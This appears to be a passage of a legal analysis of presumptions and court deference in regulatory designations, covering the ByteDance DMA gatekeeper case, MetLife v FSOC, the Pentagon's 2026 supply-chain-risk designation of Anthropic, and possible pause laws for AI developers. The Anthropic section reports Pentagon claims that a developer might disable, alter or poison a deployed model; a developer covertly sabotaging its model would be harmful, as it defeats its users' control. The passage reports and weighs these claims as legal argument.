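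A company can meet that standard without proving that it is not a gatekeeper. In its decision, the Commission had asked ByteDance for "convincing evidence", and ByteDance complained that this was too much. The judges agreed that the Commission could not demand evidence that disproves the presumption once and for all, but they rejected the complaint because the Commission had used the word "convincing" only once and had otherwise stated and applied the correct test.

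Suppose a service has 46 million monthly users in the EU, but its records show that nearly all of them arrive through an automatic redirect and leave within seconds. Those records would probably make it highly plausible that the service is not an important gateway, even if a few businesses still depend on it. The Commission would then have reason to investigate. A survey in which some users say they are getting bored with the service would at most raise a doubt.

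The company bears the burden of proof, but the Commission cannot require it to take "excessive or unrealistic steps" to defeat a presumption. The judges did not think that asking ByteDance to describe its own services came close to that.

### What counts as evidence

Under recital 23, the Commission should consider only evidence that relates directly to the "quantitative criteria". ByteDance feared that this would exclude any argument without figures, and said it would be circular if companies could use only figures to rebut a presumption based on figures.

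The judges largely agreed with ByteDance about the law. They reasoned that the three requirements are not numerical, so arguments about them need not be numerical. They added that separating numerical and non-numerical evidence is often artificial, because figures usually support a broader argument. The judges also found that recital 23's list of relevant evidence is not complete. For an entrenched position, it lists only the number of years for which the company has met the thresholds. That is practically the threshold itself, so if nothing else counted, no company could rebut the presumption.

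The evidence must still relate directly to at least one presumption. The recital explicitly excludes economic arguments about how to define the market and arguments that the company's conduct makes things cheaper or better. The Commission was also entitled to disregard ByteDance's general objections, such as the cost of compliance and the claim that the DMA was meant to help challengers like TikTok.

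A company must also submit its rebuttal with its notification. ByteDance told the court that TikTok had only 5–10% of the combined users of nine large platforms, but the judges refused to consider the figure because ByteDance had not given it to the Commission. A company may raise something new in court only to answer a point in the decision that it had no chance to comment on. The judges justified this strictness by the short time the Commission has to designate gatekeepers.

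The 5–10% figure might have mattered if ByteDance had submitted it earlier. ByteDance said the Commission had accepted small relative size as a sufficient rebuttal in its decision on Microsoft's search engine Bing and browser Edge. Microsoft had submitted data showing that Bing had 3.6% of search activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search, while Edge had 5.8% of browser activity and was ten times smaller than Chrome. ByteDance's figure is less comparable to these shares than it looks. The nine platforms it covered included YouTube, which belongs to a different category of service, and the combined total probably counts each person once for every platform they use, which makes every platform look small. TikTok was about half the size of either Facebook or Instagram.

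### Value earned in China

ByteDance argued that it had little impact on the EU market because most of its market value came from its businesses in China. The EU accounted for less than 5% of its global revenue. Its Asian services were not available in the EU, and some of its attempts to launch businesses there had failed.

The judges replied that the €75 billion threshold refers to a company's worldwide value, wherever it comes from. ByteDance could use money earned in China to strengthen TikTok in Europe. The Commission had given the example of buying innovative companies that offer similar services.

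The judges held that ByteDance had to prove that cultural or regulatory barriers prevented it from using its wealth in the EU, and that the Commission did not have to disprove this. ByteDance offered no proof, and TikTok's growth suggested the opposite. Between 2020 and 2022, TikTok's EU users increased by at least half and ByteDance's EU turnover at least doubled.

This part of the ruling shows how much a presumption can reduce what a regulator has to prove. The Commission did not have to trace Chinese profits into TikTok's European business and relied instead on what ByteDance could do with its money. Judge Collyer, by contrast, had faulted FSOC for listing what MetLife owed without estimating what would happen if the company failed. The difference lies mainly in the statutes. EU legislators had already decided that high market value together with a large number of users normally indicates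 a significant impact, while Congress gave FSOC ten factors to consider and no such presumption.

### The error over EU turnover

ByteDance did win one point of law on market impact. It had cited its EU turnover, which stayed below €7.5 billion in all three years, as evidence that its impact was small. The Commission called the turnover irrelevant because ByteDance had met the alternative test of market value.

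The judges agreed that low turnover could not defeat the presumption by itself, because companies would then have to meet both the turnover and market value tests when the law requires only one. But they held that turnover was still relevant in combination with other evidence, and that the Commission had made an error of law by refusing to consider it at all. High EU turnover indicates that a company already makes money from its European users, while high market value indicates that it could do so in the near future. A company might be able to show that its low turnover reflects a small presence in Europe with little prospect of growth, so that its worldwide value is weak evidence of the strength of its European business.

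The error did not undo the designation, because an EU court annuls a decision only if the mistake could have had a decisive effect on the outcome. The judges found that it could not:

- The error affected only one paragraph of the decision.
- Low turnover needed support from other evidence, and all of ByteDance's other arguments about its market impact had failed.
- The Commission's remaining reasons still stood, namely ByteDance's very high market value and TikTok's large and growing number of users.
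- The turnover itself was rising.

One could object that several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, and that the Commission should have been the first to weigh them together. ByteDance made a similar complaint about the decision as a whole, but the judges rejected it because the company had not identified anything specific that would have changed the result.

The Commission made a second mistake of this kind when it dismissed advertising figures that ByteDance had submitted to show that businesses did not rely much on TikTok. It called the figures irrelevant because the DMA treats online advertising as a separate category of service. The judges disagreed, since TikTok shows its advertisements on the same platform and some advertisers are also business users of the social network. During the case, the Commission accepted that such evidence could in principle be relevant.

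This time the Commission had given a second reason, that the figures were too weak. Businesses can reach people on TikTok without buying advertisements, for example by posting their own videos or paying influencers. ByteDance's figures on business use covered only businesses that had formally registered, an option TikTok introduced in 2022 and only in some member states. The judges accepted this second reason, so the first did not undermine the decision.

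A presumption therefore makes a designation much harder to overturn. The court overturned MetLife's designation because FSOC had made mistakes in the analysis that supported its whole case. The Commission's case against ByteDance rested on numbers that ByteDance accepted, and the Commission's mistakes concerned only its reasons for rejecting the rebuttal. Even without the faulty reasons, the presumption remained and ByteDance still had to rebut it.

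### No ecosystem, and users on several platforms

ByteDance next challenged the presumption that TikTok was an important gateway. It argued that, unlike Meta and Alphabet, it has no ecosystem, meaning a group of connected services that makes it hard for users to leave. The judges said that an ecosystem is typical of some gatekeepers but not required. They added that ByteDance had asserted it had none without explaining how its services in the EU relate to one another. Even if ByteDance did lack an ecosystem, that had evidently not stopped TikTok from growing to half the size of Facebook within a few years of its 2018 launch.

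The stronger argument concerned "multi-homing", which means using several competing services. ByteDance's data showed that about 82% of TikTok's users also used Instagram and 77% also used Facebook, while only 48% of Instagram users and 38% of Facebook users also used TikTok. ByteDance argued that businesses did not depend on TikTok if they could reach the same people elsewhere.

The judges answered that multi-homing is normal for social networks. On every network in ByteDance's data, more than 65% of users also used two others. If multi-homing were enough to avoid designation, almost no social network would be a gatekeeper, although the DMA expressly covers them. The judges attributed the lopsided figures to the large user bases that Facebook and Instagram already had when TikTok arrived.

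Having an account on a network also does not show how much a person uses it. The Commission had found that people, especially young people, spent more time on TikTok than on other networks, and ByteDance's figures did not measure time spent. A business that wants to reach teenagers may need TikTok even if most of them also have an Instagram account they rarely open. The judges held that a service can be an important gateway without being the only one.

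### The challenger argument

ByteDance also said that its position was not entrenched. It described TikTok as a challenger to Meta and Alphabet, which had copied its short videos with Reels and Shorts. It said those services had grown quickly and that many users and advertisers had left TikTok.

According to the judges, a company's position can be entrenched without being unassailable. TikTok had gained at least as many users and advertisers as it had lost, and it had kept growing after its competitors copied it. Meta and Alphabet's ability to compete with TikTok did little to help ByteDance's case, because both are gatekeepers themselves and the DMA is mainly meant to protect the ability of other companies to compete with gatekeepers. TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but that did not prevent it from becoming a gatekeeper later.

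The judges' treatment of TikTok's growth is probably the least satisfying part of the judgment. They used it only as evidence that TikTok's own position was strong. But TikTok was the kind of outsider that the DMA is supposed to protect, and it grew to half the size of Facebook's user base within a few years. That suggests positions in this market were less secure than the presumption implies, and another newcomer might catch up with TikTok. ByteDance could have pressed the point with data on smaller competitors, but the chart it produced in court was inadmissible because ByteDance had not given it to the Commission. The chart also showed only when competing services had launched, not how large they had become.

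### The appeal

ByteDance appealed in September 2024 (Case C-627/24 P). On 12 May 2026 the Grand Chamber, which the Court of Justice reserves for especially important cases, heard the appeal, its first on gatekeeper status (The Next Web, *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status*, 2026). ByteDance's lawyer told the 15 judges that 70–80% of TikTok users also use several other platforms (Foo, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*, 2026). The Commission's lawyer replied that particular groups of users can still depend on TikTok.

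Much of the hearing concerned how hard it should be to rebut the presumption. Courthouse News reports that ByteDance accused the General Court of effectively making it prove that TikTok was not dominant, when it should have had to show only enough to justify a market investigation. Judge Irmantas Jarukaitis asked ByteDance's lawyers several times whether they objected to the gatekeeper label itself or to the way the Commission had arrived at it. The answer could affect what ByteDance gains from winning, because if only the process was wrong, the Commission could carry out the investigation it had skipped and then designate ByteDance again.

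The Commission also argued that ByteDance was really asking for a new assessment of the facts, which is not available on appeal.

Advocate General Andrea Biondi delivered an opinion on 15 October 2026 recommending that the court dismiss ByteDance's appeal. According to Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, the court had asked for advice only on the first and third parts of ByteDance's first ground of appeal and on the Commission's request to replace some of the General Court's reasoning. The opinion does not address three other parts of ByteDance's case.

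Biondi kept "a high degree of plausibility" as the standard of proof. The company's arguments have to be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Biondi called the General Court's use of the word "exceptionally" unfortunate, but did not propose a lower standard.

Biondi's reading of the next step is more favourable to companies. Biondi concluded that the Commission cannot reject a strong enough rebuttal and designate the company without first opening a market investigation, even though the DMA provides only that it "may" open one. This would not have helped ByteDance, whose rebuttal fell short in Biondi's view too, but it would give the next company with compelling evidence a right to a proper inquiry.

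The Court of Justice could disagree with all of this. If it rules for ByteDance, the DMA will survive, but the Commission may have to redo its analysis, and other gatekeepers will have more reason to contest their designations. Their challenges have had mixed results so far. The General Court partly sided with Meta in June 2026, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026), and dismissed Apple's challenge in July, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

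### Does this turn competition law upside down?

Thibault Schrepel, who writes about competition law, argues that, on Biondi's reading, the DMA is "the inverse of Article 102" on four points of proof.

| | Abuse of dominance under Article 102 | Gatekeeper designation under the DMA |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the burden | The Commission must prove the infringement | The company must rebut the presumption |
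| How strong the company's evidence must be | The ordinary rules of evidence apply | It must show "a high degree of plausibility" |
| When the company can submit evidence | It can submit new evidence to the General Court | It must submit its rebuttal with its notification |
| What the Commission must do with it | It must analyse evidence that the conduct could not shut out competitors | It must investigate if the rebuttal is strong enough |

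Schrepel also looked for the origins of the standard and found that none of the twelve judgments Biondi cites concerns how to prove or rebut dominance. The phrase "high degree of plausibility" appears in only one of the 1,061 judgments in Schrepel's collection, the ByteDance ruling itself. If the Court of Justice follows Biondi, it will adopt a test that has not been tried in any earlier case.

Schrepel accepts that this reversal is part of the law's design and not a mistake by Biondi. The Commission can make the same point as its first reply, since legislators decided that the ordinary rules of proof were too slow for this problem and wrote different ones. The General Court gave this answer when ByteDance cited competition cases to support its late evidence.

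The Commission could add that an Article 102 decision is a finding that a company has broken the law, which the company can reasonably expect the Commission to prove. Designation involves no such finding, and a designated company pays a fine only if it later breaks the DMA's rules. That fine can reach 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

The contrast is also weaker than the word "inverse" suggests. Competition law has a shortcut too, since the Court of Justice has long treated very large market shares as evidence of dominance except in exceptional circumstances. If Biondi is right that the Commission must investigate a compelling rebuttal, both systems require it to take good evidence seriously, but they differ in how good the evidence must be before that duty begins.

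Schrepel disputes the claim that the DMA is a different kind of law. In a paper with Godefroy de Boiscuillé, he argues that the DMA's rules of conduct do much the same job as Article 102 while requiring less evidence. If so, the Commission gets the results of a competition case without having to prove one. This is a serious criticism of the legislators' choice, but it gives a court little reason to read "manifestly" to mean "possibly".

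### Presumptions about AI developers

The EU already uses a presumption of this kind for AI. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 52 lets the developer argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, in wording close to the DMA's. A legislature could attach a pause to a similar test.

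The choice of number would matter. The EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law on online content, has special rules for services that 10% of the EU's population visit each month. The Commission added ChatGPT to that list in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Counting visitors makes sense for a law about what people see online. It would be a poor test for a pause, because a developer's most dangerous model may be one it has not released, which would have no visitors.

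The DMA's thresholds are persuasive partly because they measure something very close to what the law is about. A service with 45 million users and 10,000 businesses is already close to being an important gateway. Computing power is a less direct measure of whether a model can design a biological weapon. A threshold based on it would cover the developer of a harmless weather model and miss a developer that built a dangerous model with less computing power. The DMA lets the Commission designate companies below its thresholds after a market investigation, and a pause law would need some equivalent.

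The ByteDance standard would probably decide the easy cases above the threshold well. The weather forecaster could submit its training data and test results with its notification to show that its model produces only forecasts. That evidence should be compelling enough to get the forecaster off the list, or at least to oblige the regulator to investigate. A rival with mixed test results would probably stay on the list, because such results raise only a doubt.

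Whether such a presumption is fair depends on how often developers above the threshold are dangerous. If nine out of ten are, it is reasonable to ask the tenth to show that it is not, particularly when it holds the evidence. But if only two out of ten are, the regulator would be pausing mostly harmless companies until they proved they were harmless. EU legislators had years of experience with large platforms when they set the DMA's thresholds. A legislature setting a threshold for a pause would have far less evidence, so it would have good reason to accept a weaker rebuttal than the DMA does.

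The rule on late evidence would also need changing. The number of people who used TikTok in 2022 is fixed, and ByteDance could have collected all its figures before it notified the Commission. But an AI developer may learn something important about its model a month after the regulator names the company, when a better evaluation becomes available. A pause law could keep the strict deadline for the first decision and let the developer bring new test results to the regulator later, without first having to persuade a court to consider them.

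## The view that courts should defer to the regulator's prediction

A presumption works only if legislators can find a number that tracks the danger. If they can't, someone has to forecast what each company might do, and supporters of deference want judges to leave that forecast largely to the regulator. They argue that the worst disasters are rare or have never happened, so past experience gives little basis for a probability. If a court insists on a probability for every company, the regulator will lose even when it is right, because nobody can supply one.

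A record without failures gives only a rough upper limit on the chance of failure. Suppose ten large insurers each operate for 30 years and none fails disastrously, for a total of 300 company-years. If an insurer's yearly chance of failing were above 1%, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time, so a statistician could reasonably rule out such high figures. But the true figure might be 1%, which means about one chance in ten of failing within a decade, or it might be 0.01%. AI developers have a much shorter history. If five developers each operated for three years without a disaster, even a yearly chance of 18% would be consistent with that record.

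Regulators have other evidence, such as stress tests of an insurer or capability evaluations of a model. But experts disagree about the assumptions needed to turn that evidence into a probability, and a company's lawyers can challenge every one.

### FSOC's appeal in the MetLife case

FSOC had told MetLife that the test the company wanted was "unduly high and falsely precise". It made the point again in June 2016, when it appealed against Judge Collyer's ruling. In its brief, FSOC argued that it "did not set itself the impossible task" of predicting exactly how a company's distress would affect its creditors and the market, according to Insurance Business' *Obama administration makes appeal to overturn judge's decision on MetLife*. FSOC also warned that the ruling left "one of the largest, most complex, and most interconnected financial companies" without the oversight Congress wanted, as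 ThinkAdvisor's *Government Brief Rips Into Recent MetLife Ruling* (2016) reported.

FSOC's argument is strongest on the likelihood of failure, where the data are thin. It is weaker on losses, because Collyer objected to the lack of any estimate, not to imprecision. FSOC could have made a rough prediction, such as that bondholders would probably recover between 60 and 90 cents on the dollar, and explained why.

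*MetLife v. FSOC Amicus Brief of 15 Law Profs* (2015), filed before Collyer ruled, argued that Congress had limited judges to a "highly deferential" standard and that FSOC's designation of MetLife easily met it. On appeal, Metzger, Jackson and Michael Barr, who had worked on the Dodd-Frank Act at the Treasury, supported FSOC in *Brief of Professors of Administrative Law and Financial Regulation*. Other academics supported MetLife in *Brief of Amici Curiae Academic Experts in Financial Regulation* (2016). A settlement ended the appeal in 2018 before the court ruled on these arguments.

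### How much the Supreme Court leaves to agencies

The professors' standard comes largely from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the car-safety case on which Collyer also based her test. In 1981 the federal road-safety agency revoked a rule that would have made carmakers fit airbags or automatic seat belts. It reasoned that carmakers would choose belts that drivers could easily detach, so the rule might save few lives.

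The Supreme Court confirmed that a judge's review of an agency decision is narrow. A decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to be a matter of expert opinion. The agency still lost, because it had never considered requiring airbags alone.

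The Court also accepted that the data often do not settle a question and that the agency must then use its judgment. But the agency still has to explain how it got from the evidence to the decision, and just reciting the words "substantial uncertainty" is not enough.

Supporters of deference rely even more on *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, decided the same month. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told the boards that license nuclear plants to assume that waste buried in a sealed repository would release no radiation, although nobody had yet built such a repository. An appeals court struck down the assumption, and the Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It said the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

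A regulator that forecasts whether an unfinished AI model will be able to design a pathogen could make the same argument. But the Court had specific reasons for trusting the Commission. The assumption served a limited purpose, and the Commission had used deliberately pessimistic figures elsewhere in the same calculation and had openly discussed the uncertainty. The assumption was also part of a general rule rather than a decision about a named company. An opponent of deference could argue that judges should review a prediction more closely when it is used to impose a burden on one developer. A supporter could reply that judges lack expertise on pathogens however many companies the decision covers.

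Courts will not overturn an agency's prediction just because the data behind it are thin. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Federal Communications Commission's decision to relax its limits on media ownership. The Commission had predicted that the change was unlikely to harm ownership by women and minorities, although its data on the subject had serious gaps. The Court noted that the Commission had asked the public for better data and received none, and that the law did not generally require it to commission its own studies.

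### What Loper Bright took away

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishermen challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers they had to carry on their boats. The Supreme Court used the case to overrule *Chevron* (1984), which had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still find an agency's reading persuasive.

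The Court did not change deference to agencies on facts and policy, because the law on judicial review expressly provides for it. It also accepted that Congress can give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate". A judge then decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them.

A year later, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court showed how strong the remaining deference can be. Opponents of an 88-mile railway in Utah argued that the agency approving it should have studied the extra oil drilling and refining the railway would cause. The Court told judges to give "substantial deference" to an agency's choices about the scope of such a study. The environmental law in that case requires agencies to study harm but not to prevent it, so courts may not defer as much when an agency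 orders a company to stop work.

Suppose a pause law covers any developer whose model "could enable" an attack that kills thousands of people, and one developer's model is dangerous only if a thief removes its safeguards. The judge would decide whether "could enable" includes what a thief might do, because that is a question about the statute. The judge would mostly defer to the regulator's forecasts of how likely a theft is and how much the stolen model would help an attacker. The regulator's lawyers would therefore have good reason to present as many questions as possible as forecasts.

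*Loper Bright* would also affect a new MetLife case. In 2016 FSOC could ask for deference to its view that section 113 does not require it to assess how likely a company is to fail. Today a court would interpret the section without deferring to FSOC, though the statutory phrase "could pose a threat" would still support FSOC's reading.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

No court has reviewed a pause on an AI developer. The nearest test is the Pentagon's 2026 designation of Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, as a supply-chain risk. The designation excluded Claude from military systems but did not stop Anthropic from training models.

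Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

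Formal designations followed on 3 March under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one before a federal trial judge in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

### The California ruling

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon argued that predicting supply-chain risk was within "its area of special expertise", so the court's review had to be "most deferential". This is almost the same wording as in *Baltimore Gas*. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and said the designation would fail even with "maximum deference".

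Her first reason was the statute. Section 3252 of the US military code defines the risk as one that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as describing covert acts, which do not include a supplier openly insisting on its contract terms.

She then looked for evidence that Anthropic might commit sabotage. The Pentagon relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon did not rebut this evidence. The Pentagon then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier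 than any other "black box" model.

The remaining argument was the Pentagon's claim that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found no basis for inferring a risk of sabotage from public disagreement. Before the dispute, the Pentagon had vetted the company for 18 months and given it a Top Secret clearance. The Pentagon's records showed no earlier concern about supply-chain risk.

The timing also suggested that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons afterwards. Michael wrote the memorandum one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. The day after Hegseth signed it, Michael emailed Anthropic about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here." A judge who defers to an agency need not believe an explanation that the agency's own conduct contradicts. Lin compared the case with *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court refused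 to accept a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census.

Lin also held that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She cancelled the designation and barred the agencies involved from carrying out the orders, but left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary means. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was likely.

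Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, had supported the Pentagon in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that national security cannot end judicial review, but thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a serious reason to buy from another company, but a weaker reason to conclude that the supplier might commit sabotage.

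### The appeals court ruling

A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a case about the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk covered by the Act, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported. The majority took the Pentagon's reasons largely from an under secretary's memorandum, very probably the one that Lin had found thin.

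The evidence left room for disagreement about the risk, because Anthropic cannot access a model already in use but trains the next one. Lin thought it mattered that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

The statutes also differ in wording, since Section 3252 refers to an "adversary" while the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. A supplier that changes its model out of principle fits the Act's wording much more easily. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the Act's definition, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

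Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. If Frazier is right, the end of *Chevron* did not help Anthropic much. The judges interpreted the Act themselves but still read it broadly, which left the Pentagon wide room to make predictions.

The courts also disagreed about motive. The majority held that the designation came from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, not from its speech (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). The timing supports this, since Hegseth acted the day after the refusal. But in his memorandum, Michael also counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" against it, which makes it hard to believe that speech played no part.

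CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October, when it asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. It said the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also pointed to the conflict with Lin's ruling.

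Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear this case, although such rehearings are unusual. Morse points to three important cases since 2018 in which the full court overturned a panel decision that had favoured the government. When Morse wrote on 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, so the September ruling still stood. Lin's order does not cancel the designation under the 2018 Act.

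### The list of Chinese military companies

The Pentagon also publishes a list of companies it considers part of China's military effort. Listed companies cannot get certain government contracts, and their reputations suffer. Judges have deferred to the Pentagon on much of its work on the list, but not all of it.

The phone maker Xiaomi won its case in 2021 under an earlier version of the law. The Pentagon had relied mainly on a state award to Xiaomi's founder and on the company's investments in 5G and AI. Judge Rudolph Contreras found this evidence far too weak to show a link to the military, since both technologies were becoming standard in consumer products. He suspended the designation in March, and the Pentagon agreed in May to drop it.

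DJI, which makes drones, and Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, both lost before a trial judge in 2025. They appealed, and in August 2026 the D.C. Circuit sent both cases back.

DJI's appeal shows how generous deference can be. The Pentagon had to show that DJI was receiving assistance from the Chinese government. Its public evidence was a news article reporting that China had recognized DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", which enjoy subsidies and tax breaks. DJI objected that the article showed only that it was eligible for these benefits. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) held that the Pentagon could reasonably infer that DJI was receiving them, because courts give "substantial deference" to an agency's inferences from the facts.

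The Pentagon also found that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, but in the public version of its report it blacked out the whole section on this finding except the heading. The trial judge upheld the finding using evidence from elsewhere in the report. Garcia held that a court cannot do this, because it may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. The trial judge may now read the classified version, so DJI could still lose.

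Four days later, in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) rejected the argument that national security excused the Pentagon from showing Hesai its unclassified evidence before listing it. The Pentagon said a warning would give companies time to hide their ties to China. Garcia wanted a specific explanation of how Hesai, which was publicly traded and already on the list, could do that. The judges left the listing in place while the Pentagon repeated the process properly.

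An AI regulator could therefore draw a debatable conclusion from mixed capability evaluations, and its designation would probably survive a court challenge. The regulator would be much more likely to lose if it kept all its reasoning secret to avoid publishing instructions for making a weapon. It could instead publish its conclusion and a general account of the tests, and give the dangerous details only to the judge and perhaps to the developer's security-cleared lawyers.

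### Would a court treat a pause as a security judgment?

A government defending a pause would probably call it a security judgment. That would be partly true, since the danger might be a biological weapon and some of the evidence might come from intelligence about foreign thieves.

But the Pentagon had two advantages in the D.C. Circuit that a pause regulator would lack, because it was choosing its own suppliers and the country was at war. When the court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A pause regulator would restrict what a company does in its own laboratories. The harm to the company would be larger, and a court suspending its designation would not be interfering with military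 purchasing.

For these reasons, a court would more likely review a pause as ordinary regulation of a dangerous technology, at least if a civilian agency ordered it under a statute like Dodd-Frank. The regulator would still get strong deference on what a model can do, because *Baltimore Gas* was itself a case about ordinary regulation. It would get less deference on claims about a developer's loyalty or intentions, because an expert in AI evaluations knows little more about those than a judge does.

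Congress could change this by telling courts to uphold any designation that has a rational basis, as it did in substance for FSOC, or by removing deference altogether. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would remove it by having a court decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department. If two experts disagreed about a pathogen, a judge would then have to decide between them, and might have only a few weeks to learn the biology.

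### Deference and the disfavoured developer

The most serious objection to this view is that a government could use deference to punish a company it dislikes. Every leading developer has a model that carries some risk, so an official who wants to name one can usually find a plausible forecast of harm. If judges accept plausible forecasts, the company has little to contest.

Anthropic's experience is good evidence for this objection. Trump had called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance and betrayal". On Lin's account, the government punished a critic and called it a security risk. The D.C. Circuit, however, upheld the designation in the same dispute.

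Supporters of deference can answer that motive and prediction are separate questions. A judge can accept a regulator's forecast and still ask whether the regulator would have named the company even without the motive, and Lin's ruling shows that a company can win on that question. But she had unusually good evidence, because the President and the Secretary had announced their feelings on social media before anyone wrote the risk assessment. A more careful official would say nothing in public and order the assessment first, leaving a judge with much less evidence of motive.

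A capability evaluation gives every developer the same task, so a company that suspects a grudge can ask how its competitors scored. If the regulator lists a critic of the government but not a company that scored higher, it will have to explain why. No such comparison was possible for the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic, which came from the official negotiating the contract. No test result could have proved him wrong.

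## What evidence must connect each developer to the danger

A regulator that wants to name a rival developer will often have no test results for its newest model, because the developer has not released it. The regulator will then have to rely on a proxy, a measurable fact that tends to accompany the danger, such as the computing power used in training. Supporters of company-by-company proof would let the regulator use a proxy to decide whom to investigate, but not whom to name. Supporters of a presumption would let it name the company based on the proxy and wait for the company to respond. Supporters of deference to the regulator would mostly ask whether it had explained why it expected the proxy to indicate danger.

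Two General Court rulings in summer 2026 show how a regulator can and cannot use a proxy. In June, Meta won its challenge over Facebook Marketplace but lost over Messenger, and in July Apple lost entirely.

### The sellers who disappeared from Marketplace

Marketplace is the part of Facebook where users advertise things for sale. The Commission could list it as an "online intermediation service" under the DMA only if Marketplace allowed businesses to offer goods or services to consumers. Meta did not officially record which sellers were businesses, so the Commission adapted a measure that Meta had used internally. It counted every "power seller" as a business. A power seller was an EU user who had posted at least 28 listings in a month, with at least 80% of them in the same category. More than 100,000 users qualified in each year from 2020 to 2022, which is above the DMA's threshold of 10,000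 business users.

On 31 July 2023, Meta limited each user to 20 listings a month per category, and to five for vehicles, car parts and property. A power seller needed at least 23 listings in one category (80% of 28), so no user could qualify under the new limits. Meta had announced the change in its notification on 3 July and confirmed it on 3 August. The Commission still designated Marketplace on 5 September.

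In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026), the EU General Court found that the Commission had looked at the wrong period when deciding what kind of service Meta provided. The Commission had said it needed to consider only 2020 to 2022. Under the Digital Markets Act, a three-year period applies when deciding whether a company's position is entrenched, but not when deciding what kind of service it provides. The Commission had to decide that on the facts as they stood on the day of its decision. At the hearing, it gave up its original position.

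This mistake would not have been enough to annul the designation if the Commission had also explained why Marketplace still served businesses after the change. The judges found only one vague paragraph on this point. In it, the Commission called the limits "future", although they had been in force for five weeks. It wrote that people who posted 20 furniture listings a month could still be business users "depending on the factual circumstances", but did not say which circumstances mattered. It also included three screenshots of what it took to be business listings, two of them from after the change.

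The Commission had better arguments in court. It argued that 20 listings a month makes 240 a year, and that one listing can offer many items. It also doubted that a limit on listings could have reduced more than 100,000 business users to fewer than 10,000. These points are sensible, since a furniture dealer who can advertise only 20 sofas a month is still running a business. But the first two were not in the decision, and the number of sellers in earlier years did not show who was using Marketplace in September 2023. The judges annulled the designation for Marketplace because neither Meta nor the court could tell why the Commission thought the service still qualified.

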